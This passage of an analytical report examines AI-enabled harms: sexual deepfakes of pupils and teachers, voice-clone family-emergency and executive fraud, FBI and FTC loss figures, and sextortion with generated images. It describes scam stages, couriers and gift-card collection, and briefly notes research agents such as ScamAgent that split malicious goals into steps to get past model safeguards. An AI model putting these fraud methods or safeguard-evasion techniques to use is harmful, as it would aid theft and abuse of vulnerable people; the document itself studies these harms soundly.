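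Underreporting accounts for part of that gap. In Thorn's survey, 16% of the people targeted had not sought any help. Of those who had, 60% reported the image online or blocked the person who made it, which would not show up in any ministry's figures. A little over half went to a parent, a teacher or another adult, who may not have known what to do. Many educators still knew little about the risk in November 2026, according to *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026). Some people never find out they were targeted. More than a quarter of those who told Thorn they had made a sexual deepfake said they had kept it to themselves.

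Mistakes in the surveys, by contrast, tend to inflate the count. When few people have had an experience, mistaken "yes" answers from even a small share of everyone else can outnumber the real ones. If 2% of children who had never appeared in a deepfake misread UNICEF's question, they would supply about half of the 40 positive answers in the worst-affected countries. The true number of children depicted is almost certainly many times the map's total, but 1.2 million is only a rough estimate.

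### South Korea from 2021 to 2026

South Korea has the best figures over time, although they don't all measure the same thing. 백 and 박 give the number of reports to police up to 2024. For 2025, The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025) gives the number of cases police recorded during a special crackdown. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives a state media regulator's separate counts of the deepfake sex videos it receives for review.

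| Year | Police figures | Suspects in their teens | Videos sent to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 156 reports | 65% | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 160 reports | — | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 180 reports | — | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 964 reports | 81% (January to November) | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 1,553 cases (November 2024 to October 2025) | 62% | 15,808 |
| 2026 | Fewer cases than a year earlier (November 2025 to May 2026) | — | 17,378 (January to August) |

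Reports to the police hardly changed between 2021 and 2023 and then rose more than fivefold in a year. Offences in a separate police series fell from 259 to 168 before rising to 550 in 2024. Fake nudes were already cheap in 2021, so a drop in price is a poor explanation for a jump three years later.

Publicity is a better explanation for at least part of the rise in reports. In August 2024 it emerged that members of Telegram chat rooms were sharing sexual deepfakes of people they knew, and police began a crackdown. Reports then rose from 1.85 a day to 6.98, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. The number of people making fakes can't have almost quadrupled that quickly, so many of the new reports must have concerned older fakes or ones that nobody would have reported before.

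But the rise had started earlier. Police recorded 297 cases in the first seven months of 2024, according to OPB's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). That is 1.4 a day, nearly three times the rate for 2023. A scandal at Seoul National University that spring may have prompted some of these reports, but probably not all of them.

The further 60% rise, to 1,553 in the year to October 2025, may overstate the growth in abuse. South Korea's parliament had by then made it a crime to possess or watch a sexual deepfake, so police could record cases against people who had neither made nor shared one.

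The wider offence may also explain why teenagers' share of suspects fell from 81% to 62%, if those accused only of watching were older. But police accused far more teenagers of deepfake sex crimes in the first eight months of 2025 (556) than in the same months of 2024, according to The Star's *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by teens nearly double in South Korea* (2025).

The two series moved in opposite directions in 2026. 장 (2026) reports in *사이버성폭력 사범 1506명 검거…절반이 10대* that deepfake crimes fell in the six months to May compared with a year earlier, and that police credited stricter law and tough enforcement. Yet the regulator received more videos in eight months than in all of 2025. At that pace, the year's total would be a record of about 26,000.

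Both could be right. The regulator's total counts videos of classmates and singers together, and one uploader can add hundreds. Police figures depend on complaints, so they are probably a better guide to what pupils do to each other, but they also rise and fall with public attention. 백 and 박 note that by late 2025 the country's political crisis had drawn attention away from the subject. A fall in cases could therefore mean fewer fakes, fewer complaints or both.

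Support services recorded a smaller increase than the police did. The national centre that helps victims received 1,384 reports of manipulated images in 2024, up from 423 in 2023, according to the South China Morning Post. *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports a much larger increase in the number of people aged 19 or younger who sought the centre's help, from 111 in 2018 to 3,052 in 2025. But those figures include every kind of digital sex crime, and the centre's records began only in 2018, when few people can have known it existed.

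Of 527 people depicted in the deepfake cases that South Korean police handled between 2021 and 2023, before the surge, 60% were teenagers, according to The Star (2024). A few may have been young performers, but most were surely private individuals. Ordinary teenagers were already the main group in police files when the best-known counts of deepfake websites still showed mostly celebrities.

### Why more willing pupils mean more harm

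Most beginners' attempts at fraud fail, but a beginner with a nudify app succeeds nearly every time.

The suspects' ages are the best evidence that making sexual deepfakes doesn't require skill. Of the 573 people South Korean police caught over sexual deepfakes between January and November 2024, 94 were between 10 and 13 years old. Few children that age could run a telephone scam, but making a fake of a classmate doesn't require collecting money or finding an accomplice.

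He also has easy access to photographs, like the everyday pictures the Gyeonggi boys used. He already has an audience, because he shares chat groups with the people whose opinions matter most to his classmate.

A sexual deepfake can harm the person in it even when viewers know it is fake. In CDT's survey, 83% of students agreed that sharing a sexual deepfake is as damaging to the person in it as sharing a real intimate image. Most of them were giving an opinion about other people, but accounts from families also support this view. Indicator quotes parents who told USA Today that their daughter had become afraid to go to the grocery store in case other customers had seen the images. Proving that the images were fake would have done little to ease that fear.

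The amount of harm therefore depends mainly on how many pupils decide to make deepfakes. An unskilled 12-year-old can do about as much harm with an app as a practised user, so if ten times as many pupils decide to make fakes, roughly ten times as many people will suffer, or perhaps slightly fewer if several pupils depict the same girl.

CDT's results by school size fit this. Among teachers at larger schools, 17% had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with the school, compared with 4% at smaller ones. Larger schools have more pupils who might make one, but they also have more people who might be depicted and more gossip, and are more likely to be in cities, where teachers reported more cases. The comparison can't separate these causes, but a harm that depended on rare talent would probably not vary so much with school size.

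### The chance of a case in one school

Suppose that each pupil has the same small chance q of making and sharing a sexual deepfake of someone at school in a given year, and that pupils decide independently. In a school of n pupils, the chance of at least one case is again

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If 0.02% of pupils would make a sexual deepfake in a given year, a school of 1,000 has an 18% chance of at least one case that year. If 0.2% would, the chance is 86%. Even at the higher rate, an average of 998 of the 1,000 pupils do nothing wrong, so a change too small to notice in pupils' general behaviour can take a school from probably having no case in a year to very likely having one.

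The number of people making sexual deepfakes rises faster than the number of schools with a case. As the average number of makers per school rises tenfold, from 0.2 to 2, the chance that a school has at least one case rises less than fivefold. Once most schools have had a case, the count of affected schools would level off even if the abuse kept growing.

The lower rate is close to what CDT's finding implies. If 15% of schools with 1,000 pupils had a case in a year, q would be about 0.016%. But the 15% is the share of students who had heard of a case, and some students at affected schools won't have heard, so the true rate could be a good deal higher. At 0.02%, the chance is 5% for a school of 250 pupils and 18% for a school of 1,000. That gap is similar to the one CDT found between smaller and larger schools, though this may be a coincidence.

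Pupils don't decide independently, because they show each other apps and egg each other on. Suppose 0.2% of pupils take part each year, but always in groups of eight, like the boys in Gyeonggi. A school of 1,000 would then average two participants a year, or a quarter of a group, and its chance of a case would be only 22%. Most schools would have no participants in a given year, and a few would have eight or more. This is one reason to be wary of using the share of young people who have made fakes to forecast cases at a particular school.

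### Most pupils never do it

Access to the tools has spread much further than their use. In Thorn's survey, only 2% of young people said they had made a sexual deepfake of someone. Most of them found the tools through social media or a search engine, which the other 98% presumably use too. Some makers will have lied, but even if the true figure were five times as high, 90% of young people would not have made one.

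That 2% amounts to about 24 people, so Thorn's other findings about makers are uncertain. Among them, about three quarters had depicted women or girls, over 30% had depicted minors, and more than half had shared the images with friends or people at school.

This is consistent with the idea that harm grows with the attacker pool, the people both able and willing to commit the abuse. But if nearly every pupil with a phone is already able, any further growth in the pool would have to come mostly from more pupils becoming willing.

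Willingness to make sexual deepfakes can change, and it may be easier to change in teenagers than in adults who want revenge. More than 80% of the young people in Thorn's survey recognised that sexual deepfakes harm the person depicted. The 9% who saw no harm mostly argued that the images aren't real or that nobody gets physically hurt. Seoul police investigator Cho Seung-no described a similar attitude among many young suspects in The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). He said they had treated the fakes as entertainment to share with friends, and many said they hadn't realised it was a serious offence. Pupils like these might stop if someone explained how serious it is, or start because a friend made it look funny. They probably don't expect to be caught, either. Only 34% of the students CDT surveyed thought their school was good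 at catching pupils who share sexual deepfakes.

Sharing real intimate pictures without consent is also still more common than sharing sexual deepfakes. In CDT's survey, 31% of students had heard of it happening at their school, twice as many as had heard of a sexual deepfake. Because 7% had heard of both, including deepfakes raises the total only from 31% to 39%.

The share of pupils who say they have heard of a deepfake at their school can also rise when the number of deepfakes does not. In a survey by South Korea's education ministry after the 2024 scandal, 97% of the pupils who took part knew about that year's school deepfakes, and 75% (86% of girls) said the cases had made them anxious. ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* reports that people also shared lists of supposedly affected schools, which nobody formally verified. If CDT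 had asked its question in Seoul that autumn, a pupil whose school was on one of those lists could have answered yes even if there had never been a deepfake.

Worry can also inflate the number of reports. Gyeonggi's response team logged 133 reports in the month after the scandal broke, but 백 and 박 list only 95 cases of faked or misused images that the province's support centre handled in all of 2024. The two counts may follow different rules, but some callers were probably asking whether a fake of them existed, a reasonable fear when any classmate could make one.

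The Thorn and UNICEF surveys avoid this problem by asking young people about themselves, but neither can show a trend on its own. To measure a trend, researchers would need to ask the same age group the same question every year, and also ask whether the person who made the fake went to the respondent's school.

### Teachers

The South Korean education ministry's count of 617 people who appear in these images included 27 teachers and two other staff. With roughly 12 pupils to every teacher, a teacher was about half as likely as a pupil to be in the count.

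American teachers described a much higher share. Of the 103 teachers in CDT's survey who had heard of a sexual deepfake at their school, 58% said it depicted a student, and 43% said it depicted a teacher, administrator or other staff member. They could choose more than one answer, so an incident with ten girls and one teacher would count once for each group. Teachers are also more likely to hear about a fake of a colleague than about one that a few pupils have kept on their phones. The 43% is therefore a poor measure of what share of the people depicted are teachers, but it suggests that such cases aren't rare.

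Some of the pupils who know a teacher will have a grudge against them. If 0.02% of those pupils made a sexual deepfake of the teacher each year, a teacher known to 500 pupils would have about a 10% chance of appearing in one that year. The real rate must be far lower, because teachers would otherwise talk about the problem much more than they do.

Adults who work in schools can also get hold of teachers' photographs. Seoul Shinmun's *PC 점검한다더니”…女교직원 194명 사진 빼돌려 딥페이크 영상 만든 30대男* (2026) reports that a man in his thirties who maintained computers at 19 schools in Busan copied about 220,000 photographs and videos from staff machines, including pictures of 194 women. He used some of the material to make 20 fake sexual videos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for this and other offences, including secret filming. A pupil could make a fake without such access, using a photograph from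 the staff page of the school website.

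## Voice cloning in fraud

Cloning a voice is only a small part of committing fraud, whereas a pupil with a nudify app can do nearly all the harm alone. The criminal also needs someone to call, a story that stays believable when the victim asks questions, and a way to collect the money. Voice cloning took days of studio work in 2019 and was almost free by 2025. Yet American reports of people posing as relatives or friends rose mainly between 2019 and 2021, and fell slightly between 2022 and 2024.

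### The stages of a family-emergency call

The family-emergency or grandparent scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, is much older than cheap voice cloning. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC says impostor scams are growing fast* (2011) described con artists already switching from these calls to hacked Facebook accounts, because the calls only worked on a gullible older person who was "perhaps forgetful or hard of hearing".

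Voice cloning makes the criminal's first step, choosing whom to call, more laborious. A caller who imitates no particular grandchild can work through a list of older people's telephone numbers, while a caller with a clone has to match a recording of a young man to his own grandmother's number.

Next, the caller has to sound like the relative, which voice cloning makes cheap. Without a clone, the caller has to hope that the grandmother attributes any difference in the voice to distress or a bad connection.

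The caller then has to keep her talking until she agrees to pay. *Examples of Family Emergency Scams*, from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, lists the usual methods. Callers insist that the matter is urgent and ask her to keep it secret, so that she doesn't check with the rest of the family. *Imposter Scams*, American government advice from 2012, also describes an accomplice who plays a judge, lawyer or police officer. This helps to explain how the scam worked without cloning, because the "grandson" can hand over to a "lawyer" after a few moments, and the grandmother doesn't know what the lawyer should sound like.

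Finally, someone has to collect the money and move it out of reach. American prosecutors have charged a group of Canadians, mostly from the Montreal area, with running a grandparent scam. According to the IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment*, someone posing as a bail bondsman came to the victim's home later the same day to pick up the cash, typically thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Criminals benefit from using cash because banks can sometimes stop a transfer. The FTC (2025) reports that the FBI and its banking partners froze $469 million of the $651.5 million lost in 2,651 cases they took up in 2024. But collecting cash requires a courier who can reach the victim's home in time, and the police may catch the courier.

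These scams take a lot of people. In 2025, prosecutors charged 25 Canadians with stealing $21 million over three years from older people in 45 states, according to Straight Arrow News' *25 Canadians stole $21 million in 3-year ‘grandparent scam’ from older Americans*. They also charged five alleged call-centre managers with money laundering. Seven more people faced charges in May 2026, according to CP24's *More suspects from Montreal charged in massive grandparent scam in the US* (2026). The operation had been active since 2021, two years before Mollick made his one-minute clone. The IRS describes callers reading from a script refined over time, which doesn't require a cloned voice.

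A voice clone could have earned the group more if its income was limited by how many people its callers persuaded rather than by how many payments its couriers could collect. Suppose a group has ten couriers who can each make two collections a day. If its callers already persuade 20 people a day, persuading ten more brings in nothing until the group finds more couriers. If the couriers are often idle, each extra person persuaded adds to the group's income. At an average of $10,000 a payment, $21 million over three years is only about two payments a day. The Montreal group's couriers were therefore probably not too busy to collect more, although with victims spread over 45 states, there may often have been no courier near enough. More convincing calls might well have earned the group more money.

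### What listeners notice

The 80% figure mentioned earlier, for how often listeners take a clone for the real person, comes from Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They used a commercial service to clone 220 speakers from two short recordings of each. In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. The median listener answered "same" for 100% of pairs when both clips were real recordings of one person, 83% when one clip was a clone, and 11% when the clips were real recordings of two different people with similar voices.

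In the other test, 300 people listened to single clips and judged whether each was real. They recognised 61% of the clones as AI, but also mistook about a third of the real voices for AI. A family that judged calls by voice alone would therefore sometimes reject a real call from a relative.

The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and the listeners were judging strangers' voices. Outside an experiment, people may pay less attention to the voice, which Barrington and colleagues think would make them easier to fool. Listeners found longer clips and unscripted speech easier to judge, so the researchers suggest asking the caller open-ended questions. For the same reason, a criminal using a clone would benefit from keeping the grandson's part short, which handing the call over to the "lawyer" already does.

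Most listening experiments use neutral sentences, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls about bank accounts, taxes and prizes. Its 22 participants each heard 16 clips, half of them AI, and judged correctly only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The clips came from just two AI voices and two human speakers, so the low score may reflect those four voices. The AI voices were also stock voices that didn't imitate any particular person. A criminal who poses as a bank employee doesn't need a clone, since the customer doesn't know the employee, but a convincing synthetic voice saves him from paying someone to speak.

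Neither experiment included a request for money. The results make it plausible that a cloned voice gets a caller through the first few seconds of a call, but they can't show how many more people would then hand over money.

### Impersonating an executive

Criminals who impersonate a company's executives can take far more from one victim. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to a supposed supplier after a phone call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The Wall Street Journal reported the case, and the company's insurer believed the caller had used AI. In early 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup paid $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Barrington and colleagues cite CNN's report of the Arup case as an example of large-scale fraud.

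Some employees send large sums to suppliers as part of their job, so criminals who target a company don't need anyone to collect cash from a house. They still need bank accounts to receive the payment, and they have to empty those accounts before anyone at the company becomes suspicious.

Criminals who target companies can also afford much more preparation. At $50 an hour, 500 hours of research on one company would cost $25,000, or 0.1% of what the Arup criminals took. The same amount of research on a grandmother would cost more than twice the $10,000 she might pay.

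The price of a clone was never much of an obstacle to this kind of fraud, because someone who hopes to steal €220,000 can pay for days of studio work. Cheaper cloning might tempt more people to try, but most of them wouldn't know who approves payments at the company or what an ordinary request looks like. A more convincing clone could help the few who do, especially if it can answer questions live.

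### The FBI's first count of AI losses

In April 2026 the FBI published figures on AI-related losses for the first time, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that contained AI-related information, with losses of $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. That was about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

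The table shows the types of fraud closest to the cases above. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to trick a company into sending money. The FBI refers to family-emergency calls as "distress scams" and counts them under confidence and romance scams.

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Average loss | AI-related share of all losses to this type |
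|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $145,000 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30 million | $224,000 | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19 million | $30,000 | 2.0% |
| Distress scams only | Not given | Just over $5 million | Not given | Not given |

The average loss in business email compromise complaints that mentioned AI is nearly twice the $122,000 average in those that didn't. This may mean that criminals save AI for the largest thefts, or that companies investigate large losses more thoroughly and so discover the AI. Because only 135 complaints mentioned AI, a few huge losses could also explain the difference. A single loss the size of Arup's would make up more than 80% of the $30 million total.

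The FBI's wording leaves it unclear whether the $5 million covers all distress scams or only those that used AI. If it covers all of them, the FBI must be hearing about only some, because the Montreal group alone allegedly took about $7 million a year.

All these figures depend on victims noticing AI and mentioning it. A grandmother who learns that her grandson was safe at home may assume that a human impersonator fooled her, so the totals are usually best read as minimums. They can also overcount, because some people will blame AI for a call that a human impersonator made. "AI-related information" is also a broad description that might cover a complaint about a bogus share-trading program that claimed to use AI, even if nobody was imitated.

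The FBI takes the total losses from investment fraud, over $8 billion, as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Some victims probably don't, but the total doesn't prove it, since many of those frauds may have involved no AI.

The crime types listed in the AI section also account for only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, leaving nearly 9,000 complaints and $95 million unexplained.

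### Famous faces in investment fraud

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-related losses, and much of it still depicts famous people. The FBI describes investment clubs that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives or other trusted figures to advertise fake investments. Most of the people who lose money are private individuals. People aged 60 and over made 14% of all AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses.

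Criminals who need a face that strangers trust had little reason to switch to less famous people when fakes became cheaper. Cheap cloning also makes famous voices cheaper to imitate. In January 2024, tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that the man who made the recording received $150 for it.

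The use of celebrities in fraud is older than deepfakes. In a case against the company Nudge, the FTC alleged that celebrities had advertised property-investment seminars by promising to reveal how to make "amazing profits", and that the organisers then sold people more training. The FTC later sent customers more than $14.5 million in refunds. A fake video lets a criminal do something similar without paying the celebrity or getting their consent.

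It is unclear how much of the $632 million depended on such videos. The FBI also counts investment frauds in which criminals used AI to write messages, and a single fraud can use both.

### Reports of fake relatives since 2019

The FTC's complaint database goes back further than the FBI's count of AI losses. The figures below come from the FTC's *CSN Annual Data Book 2024* and the 2021 edition, which gives the numbers for 2019 to 2021.

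| Year | Posing as family or friends | Posing as a business | Posing as the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20,138 | 106,732 | 391,819 |
| 2020 | 25,444 | 156,929 | 179,267 |
| 2021 | 35,940 | 394,742 | 396,302 |
| 2022 | 37,340 | 399,753 | 197,496 |
| 2023 | 33,759 | 475,110 | 228,202 |
| 2024 | 34,377 | 450,104 | 265,975 |

Reports of criminals posing as relatives or friends rose by 78% between 2019 and 2021, when making a good voice clone still took some effort. They fell by 8% between 2022 and 2024, as cloning became quick and cheap. Over those last two years, reports of criminals posing as businesses rose by 13% and reports of criminals posing as officials rose by 35%, although neither group needs to sound like anyone the victim knows. If cheap clones had caused a surge in family-emergency calls, reports of fake relatives and friends should have grown fastest.

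The category only roughly matches the crime. It includes scammers who pose as friends, and it doesn't separate telephone calls from text messages or record whether the caller used a clone, so voice-clone calls could have increased while an older version of the scam declined. The counts also omit how much each person lost.

### Little extra harm, or harm that nobody records

One reading of this evidence is that organisation and money collection limit the scam, so cheap cloning adds little. The scam's age, the number of people in the Montreal case and the flat FTC counts all support this reading. The "lawyer" also supports it, because that role let criminals keep the imitation short long before they could automate it.

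The harm may also be large but underreported. The FTC cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, which handles consumer complaints. It estimates that fraud of all kinds cost older Americans between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, roughly 4 to 34 times the $2.4 billion they reported.

The same multipliers give a rough ceiling for losses to family-emergency fraud. Posing as family or friends wasn't among the ten types of fraud that cost people aged 60 and over the most in 2024. The tenth type cost them $33 million, so their reported losses to this type were below that. Multiplying $33 million by 4 gives about $130 million, and multiplying by 34 gives $1.1 billion. Both are far above the FBI's $5 million, but they include calls without a cloned voice, and people may report this kind of fraud more or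 less often than others.

So a great deal of harm may go unrecorded, but a large increase in harm is much less likely to have been missed. If the true number of cases had doubled between 2022 and 2024 while reports fell by 8%, the share of victims who complain would have had to fall by more than half. News stories about cloned voices seem more likely to have raised that share. Victims may never learn that the voice was synthetic, but they nearly always learn that the call was a scam, because they eventually speak to the real grandson. The FTC's counts therefore avoid the main weakness of the FBI's.

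Cheap voice cloning probably caused few additional family-emergency frauds up to 2024. It may have made some calls more profitable by persuading people who would have noticed an unfamiliar voice, or by making victims willing to send more money.

Losses to fake relatives are less clear for 2025. The FTC (2026) reports that Americans lost $3.5 billion to impostors of every kind that year, including nearly $1 billion to fake businesses and about $920 million to fake officials. The remaining $1.6 billion or so covers romance scams, fake technical support, and fake relatives and friends. The announcement doesn't divide it further, so it could include a large rise in losses to fake relatives.

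### When software holds the conversation

A voice clone that only reads prepared lines still needs a person to do the persuading, whereas an AI agent, a language model that can act on its own, can listen, answer questions and speak in the cloned voice. Bhatti and colleagues describe one such system for fraudulent phone calls, built by Figueiredo and colleagues. In controlled experiments, it obtained sensitive information from people at substantial rates. Another system, ScamAgent, stores what the other person has said and breaks a malicious goal into smaller steps that get past a model's safeguards.

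These experiments show that software can do the caller's job, but not how many criminals use it that way. The FBI reports that investment fraudsters already use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to its recipient. It describes AI use in family-emergency scams mainly as voice cloning. There is little public evidence so far that criminals use AI agents to conduct those calls in large numbers.

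If AI agents replace human callers, the economics of fraud could change more than they did with voice cloning. Suppose one call in 1,000 succeeds. At $3 a call, mostly for the caller's time, each success has to bring in $3,000 to cover the cost. If an agent makes the same call for ten cents, $100 is enough. Criminals could then profit from calling people with very little money, whom they previously had good reason to leave alone.

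Small thefts are also easier to collect, because a victim can pay $100 by reading a gift card number over the telephone, and the criminal doesn't have to send a courier. According to the FTC, gift cards are already among the payment methods that older people mention most often when they report fraud. An AI agent could therefore get around the problem of collecting money by making many small thefts worthwhile. The criminal would still have to turn thousands of gift cards into cash, and issuers can limit purchases or freeze the cards.

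Automation would also leave the police less to find. According to the IRS, Canadian police searched a call centre in Quebec in June 2024 and found a man whom prosecutors accuse of playing the "attorney". An AI agent doesn't need a room full of callers, any of whom might be arrested or talk to the police. A group that wanted $10,000 in cash would still need couriers.

An agent with a cloned voice could search online for names and relationships, at some cost per family, but many grandparents' phone numbers are not publicly linked to their grandchildren's videos. Criminals may find it easier to automate fake bank calls, which require neither a cloned voice nor information about the victim's family.

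Many small automated thefts should raise the number of reports and lower the typical loss. Yet among people aged 60 and over who reported losing money, the median loss rose from $650 in 2023 to $900 in 2024. That median covers every type of fraud and changes with how common each type is, and 2024 is early in the use of AI agents, so the figures for family-emergency calls in 2025 and 2026 will be a better test.

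## Sextortion with and without generated images

Financial sextortion already earns criminals many small payments, often by gift card, and it grew into a mass crime largely without AI. In most cases researchers have examined, the criminal threatened to release a real picture that the victim had sent. With a generated image, a criminal can threaten someone who never sent anything, so AI could still change who is at risk.

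### How the threat usually works

Thorn and NCMEC's *Trends in Financial Sextortion* (2024) describes the typical case. A criminal poses online as someone about the victim's age and offers to exchange intimate pictures. When the victim sends one, the criminal threatens to show it to family, friends or followers unless the victim pays. NCMEC, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, is an American organisation that collects reports of child sexual exploitation from technology companies and the public. In its sextortion reports that gave the victim's age and sex, 90% of victims were boys aged 14 to 17.

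In older cases, reported to NCMEC from 2013 to 2016, 78% of the victims were girls. Most perpetrators wanted more pictures, and only 7% wanted money.

Among the reports that mentioned sums, the median demand was $390 and the median payment was $100. More than a quarter of the victims who mentioned paying also described further demands. NCMEC (2026) advises young people to get help before they decide whether to pay, because paying rarely ends the blackmail.

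Adults are also targets of sextortion. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about it in 2025, including cases where the criminal wanted pictures instead of money.

| Age | Complainants | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
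| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,200 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,430 |

The averages include people who paid nothing, so those who paid lost more on average. Losses probably rise with age because older people have more money to hand over. People aged 60 and over made about a tenth of the complaints that gave an age, but suffered a third of the losses.

Financial losses are a poor measure of the harm to young people. In *Protecting Our Children Online Against the Evolving Offender*, Coffren (2025) told the US Senate that NCMEC knew of more than three dozen teenage boys who had died by suicide since 2021 after financial sextortion. Coffren, who runs NCMEC's work on exploited children, thinks there are probably other deaths that nobody has connected with the crime.

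### What a generated image changes

Thorn's *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025) quotes a 13-year-old boy who thought nobody could threaten him because he had never taken a sexual picture of himself. AI removes that protection. Coffren explains that a criminal can now turn an ordinary photograph of a child from social media into a sexual deepfake and use it for blackmail. In Axios' *AI's darkest turn*, another NCMEC official describes children who received explicit images made from their own profile pictures, sent by criminals they had never spoken to. The criminals told them that nobody would believe the images were fake.

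A generated image also saves time. Suppose one in 20 of the teenagers a criminal approaches sends a picture. With fakes, the criminal could threaten all 20 and earn as much even if each threat were only a twentieth as likely to succeed.

Threats based on fakes may well succeed less often. A boy who never sent a picture has less to confess, so he may find it easier to tell his parents. But as the school cases show, knowing that an image is fake doesn't remove the fear of other people seeing it. In *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,953 people aged 16 to 18. Of the 220 who had experienced sextortion, one in five had complied with a demand, and 9% had sent money or something else of financial value. The researchers did not compare how often victims complied when the pictures were real and when they were altered, so it is unclear how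 much less effective a fake is.

Long before criminals had AI, they could threaten people who had never sent them an image. The FBI mentions cases that begin with only a claim to have a revealing picture. In Thorn and NCMEC's reports, some criminals paired an ordinary photograph of a child's face with someone else's faceless nude and said the child had sent both. This costs nothing and takes no skill, so generation cost was never much of an obstacle to crude threats, and AI mainly makes them more convincing.

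### Reports since 2022

NCMEC began tracking financial sextortion in 2022, and its count has risen every year.

| Year | Reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC |
|---|---|
| 2022 | About 11,000 |
| 2023 | About 27,000 |
| 2024 | More than 33,000 or 36,000 |
| 2025 | More than 50,000 |

The 2025 total averages 137 reports a day. The earlier figures are less certain. For 2024, Coffren reported more than 33,000, up 24% on 2023, but NCMEC has since published a figure of more than 36,000. The 2023 figure in the table is calculated from Coffren's growth rate. The 2022 figure is calculated from the 150% rise between 2022 and 2023 that Wolbers and colleagues cite from NCMEC, assuming that rise refers to the same series.

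That first rise is probably exaggerated. Thorn and NCMEC reviewed eight weeks of reports from 2022 and found 4,366 that concerned sextortion, but NCMEC's analysts had labelled only 44% of these as sextortion. At that rate, there would have been about 28,000 sextortion reports over the full year. If two-thirds of them involved money, as in the year to August 2023, around 19,000 were reports of financial sextortion. Some of the apparent growth to 27,000 may therefore have come from analysts getting better at recognising the crime.

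A new law inflated the later figures. The REPORT Act, which took effect in May 2024, requires technology companies to tell NCMEC when they learn of online enticement. Reporting was previously voluntary. Online enticement means communicating with a child online in order to commit a sexual offence, and it includes sextortion. Reports of enticement of every kind rose by 192% in 2024 and 158% in 2025, and Coffren attributes the recent increase largely to the Act.

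Half-yearly counts help separate the Act's effect from real growth. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gives 13,842 reports of financial sextortion in the first half of 2024 and 23,593 in the first half of 2025, a rise of 70%. Subtracting these from the yearly totals leaves 19,000 to 22,000 for the second half of 2024 and about 26,000 for the second half of 2025. The steepest half-yearly rise, roughly 40 to 60%, therefore came just after the Act, and growth had slowed to about 12% by the second half of 2025. Much of the 70% rise was probably extra reporting, but the Act can't explain the growth that came before it.

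Companies' reporting practices also affect the counts, because companies supplied 85% of the sextortion reports that Thorn and NCMEC studied. More than half of the companies' reports came from Instagram. Its reports fell in early 2023, apparently because it was slower to submit them, and its delays later exceeded a month. Members of the public mentioned Snapchat almost as often as Instagram, but Snapchat submitted fewer than a quarter as many reports. Some of the mid-2022 rise may also have followed a warning that NCMEC gave the companies that June. NCMEC also says that criminals are moving conversations to encrypted apps more quickly, which hides cases from the companies and lowers the count.

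Surveys don't depend on the companies, but they have other problems. In 2023, 6% of Americans aged 9 to 17 told Thorn that someone had threatened them with a sexual image. In autumn 2024, 20% of those aged 13 to 17 did. Thorn believes the crime has grown, but notes that the question came at the end of the first survey and near the start of the second, which may have affected the answers. The first survey also included younger children. Only about one in five victims in the second survey had faced a demand for money.

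The Australian survey gives better evidence of a recent rise in threats to boys, because it compares people who answered the same questions at the same time. Among victims, 42% of young men had experienced sextortion in the previous 12 months, compared with 19% of young women. Nearly four-fifths of the men had faced a financial demand, compared with a third of the women. Boys were slightly older when it first happened, which partly explains why more of their cases were recent. The rest of the difference is consistent with a real increase in financial sextortion, though probably a smaller one than NCMEC's totals suggest.

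### How often the pictures are fake

The best-known estimate of how often sextortion involves fake or inauthentic images is 11%, from Thorn and NCMEC's analysis of reports from 2020 to 2023. That figure covers only the 31% of reports that explained how the criminal had obtained a picture, 82% of which described an exchange of intimate pictures. Most of the 11% involved pictures of somebody else, so AI and photo editing together featured in no more than about 5% of the reports that gave an explanation. Some children may also have called a real picture fake because they were ashamed of having sent it.

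CameraForensics' *What is online child sexual extortion (‘sextortion’)?* (2026) cites the 11% to support a warning from Britain's National Crime Agency that criminals increasingly use AI to generate intimate images. The warning may be right, but the 11% is weak evidence for it. A single figure for the whole period cannot show an increase, and most of the images did not involve AI.

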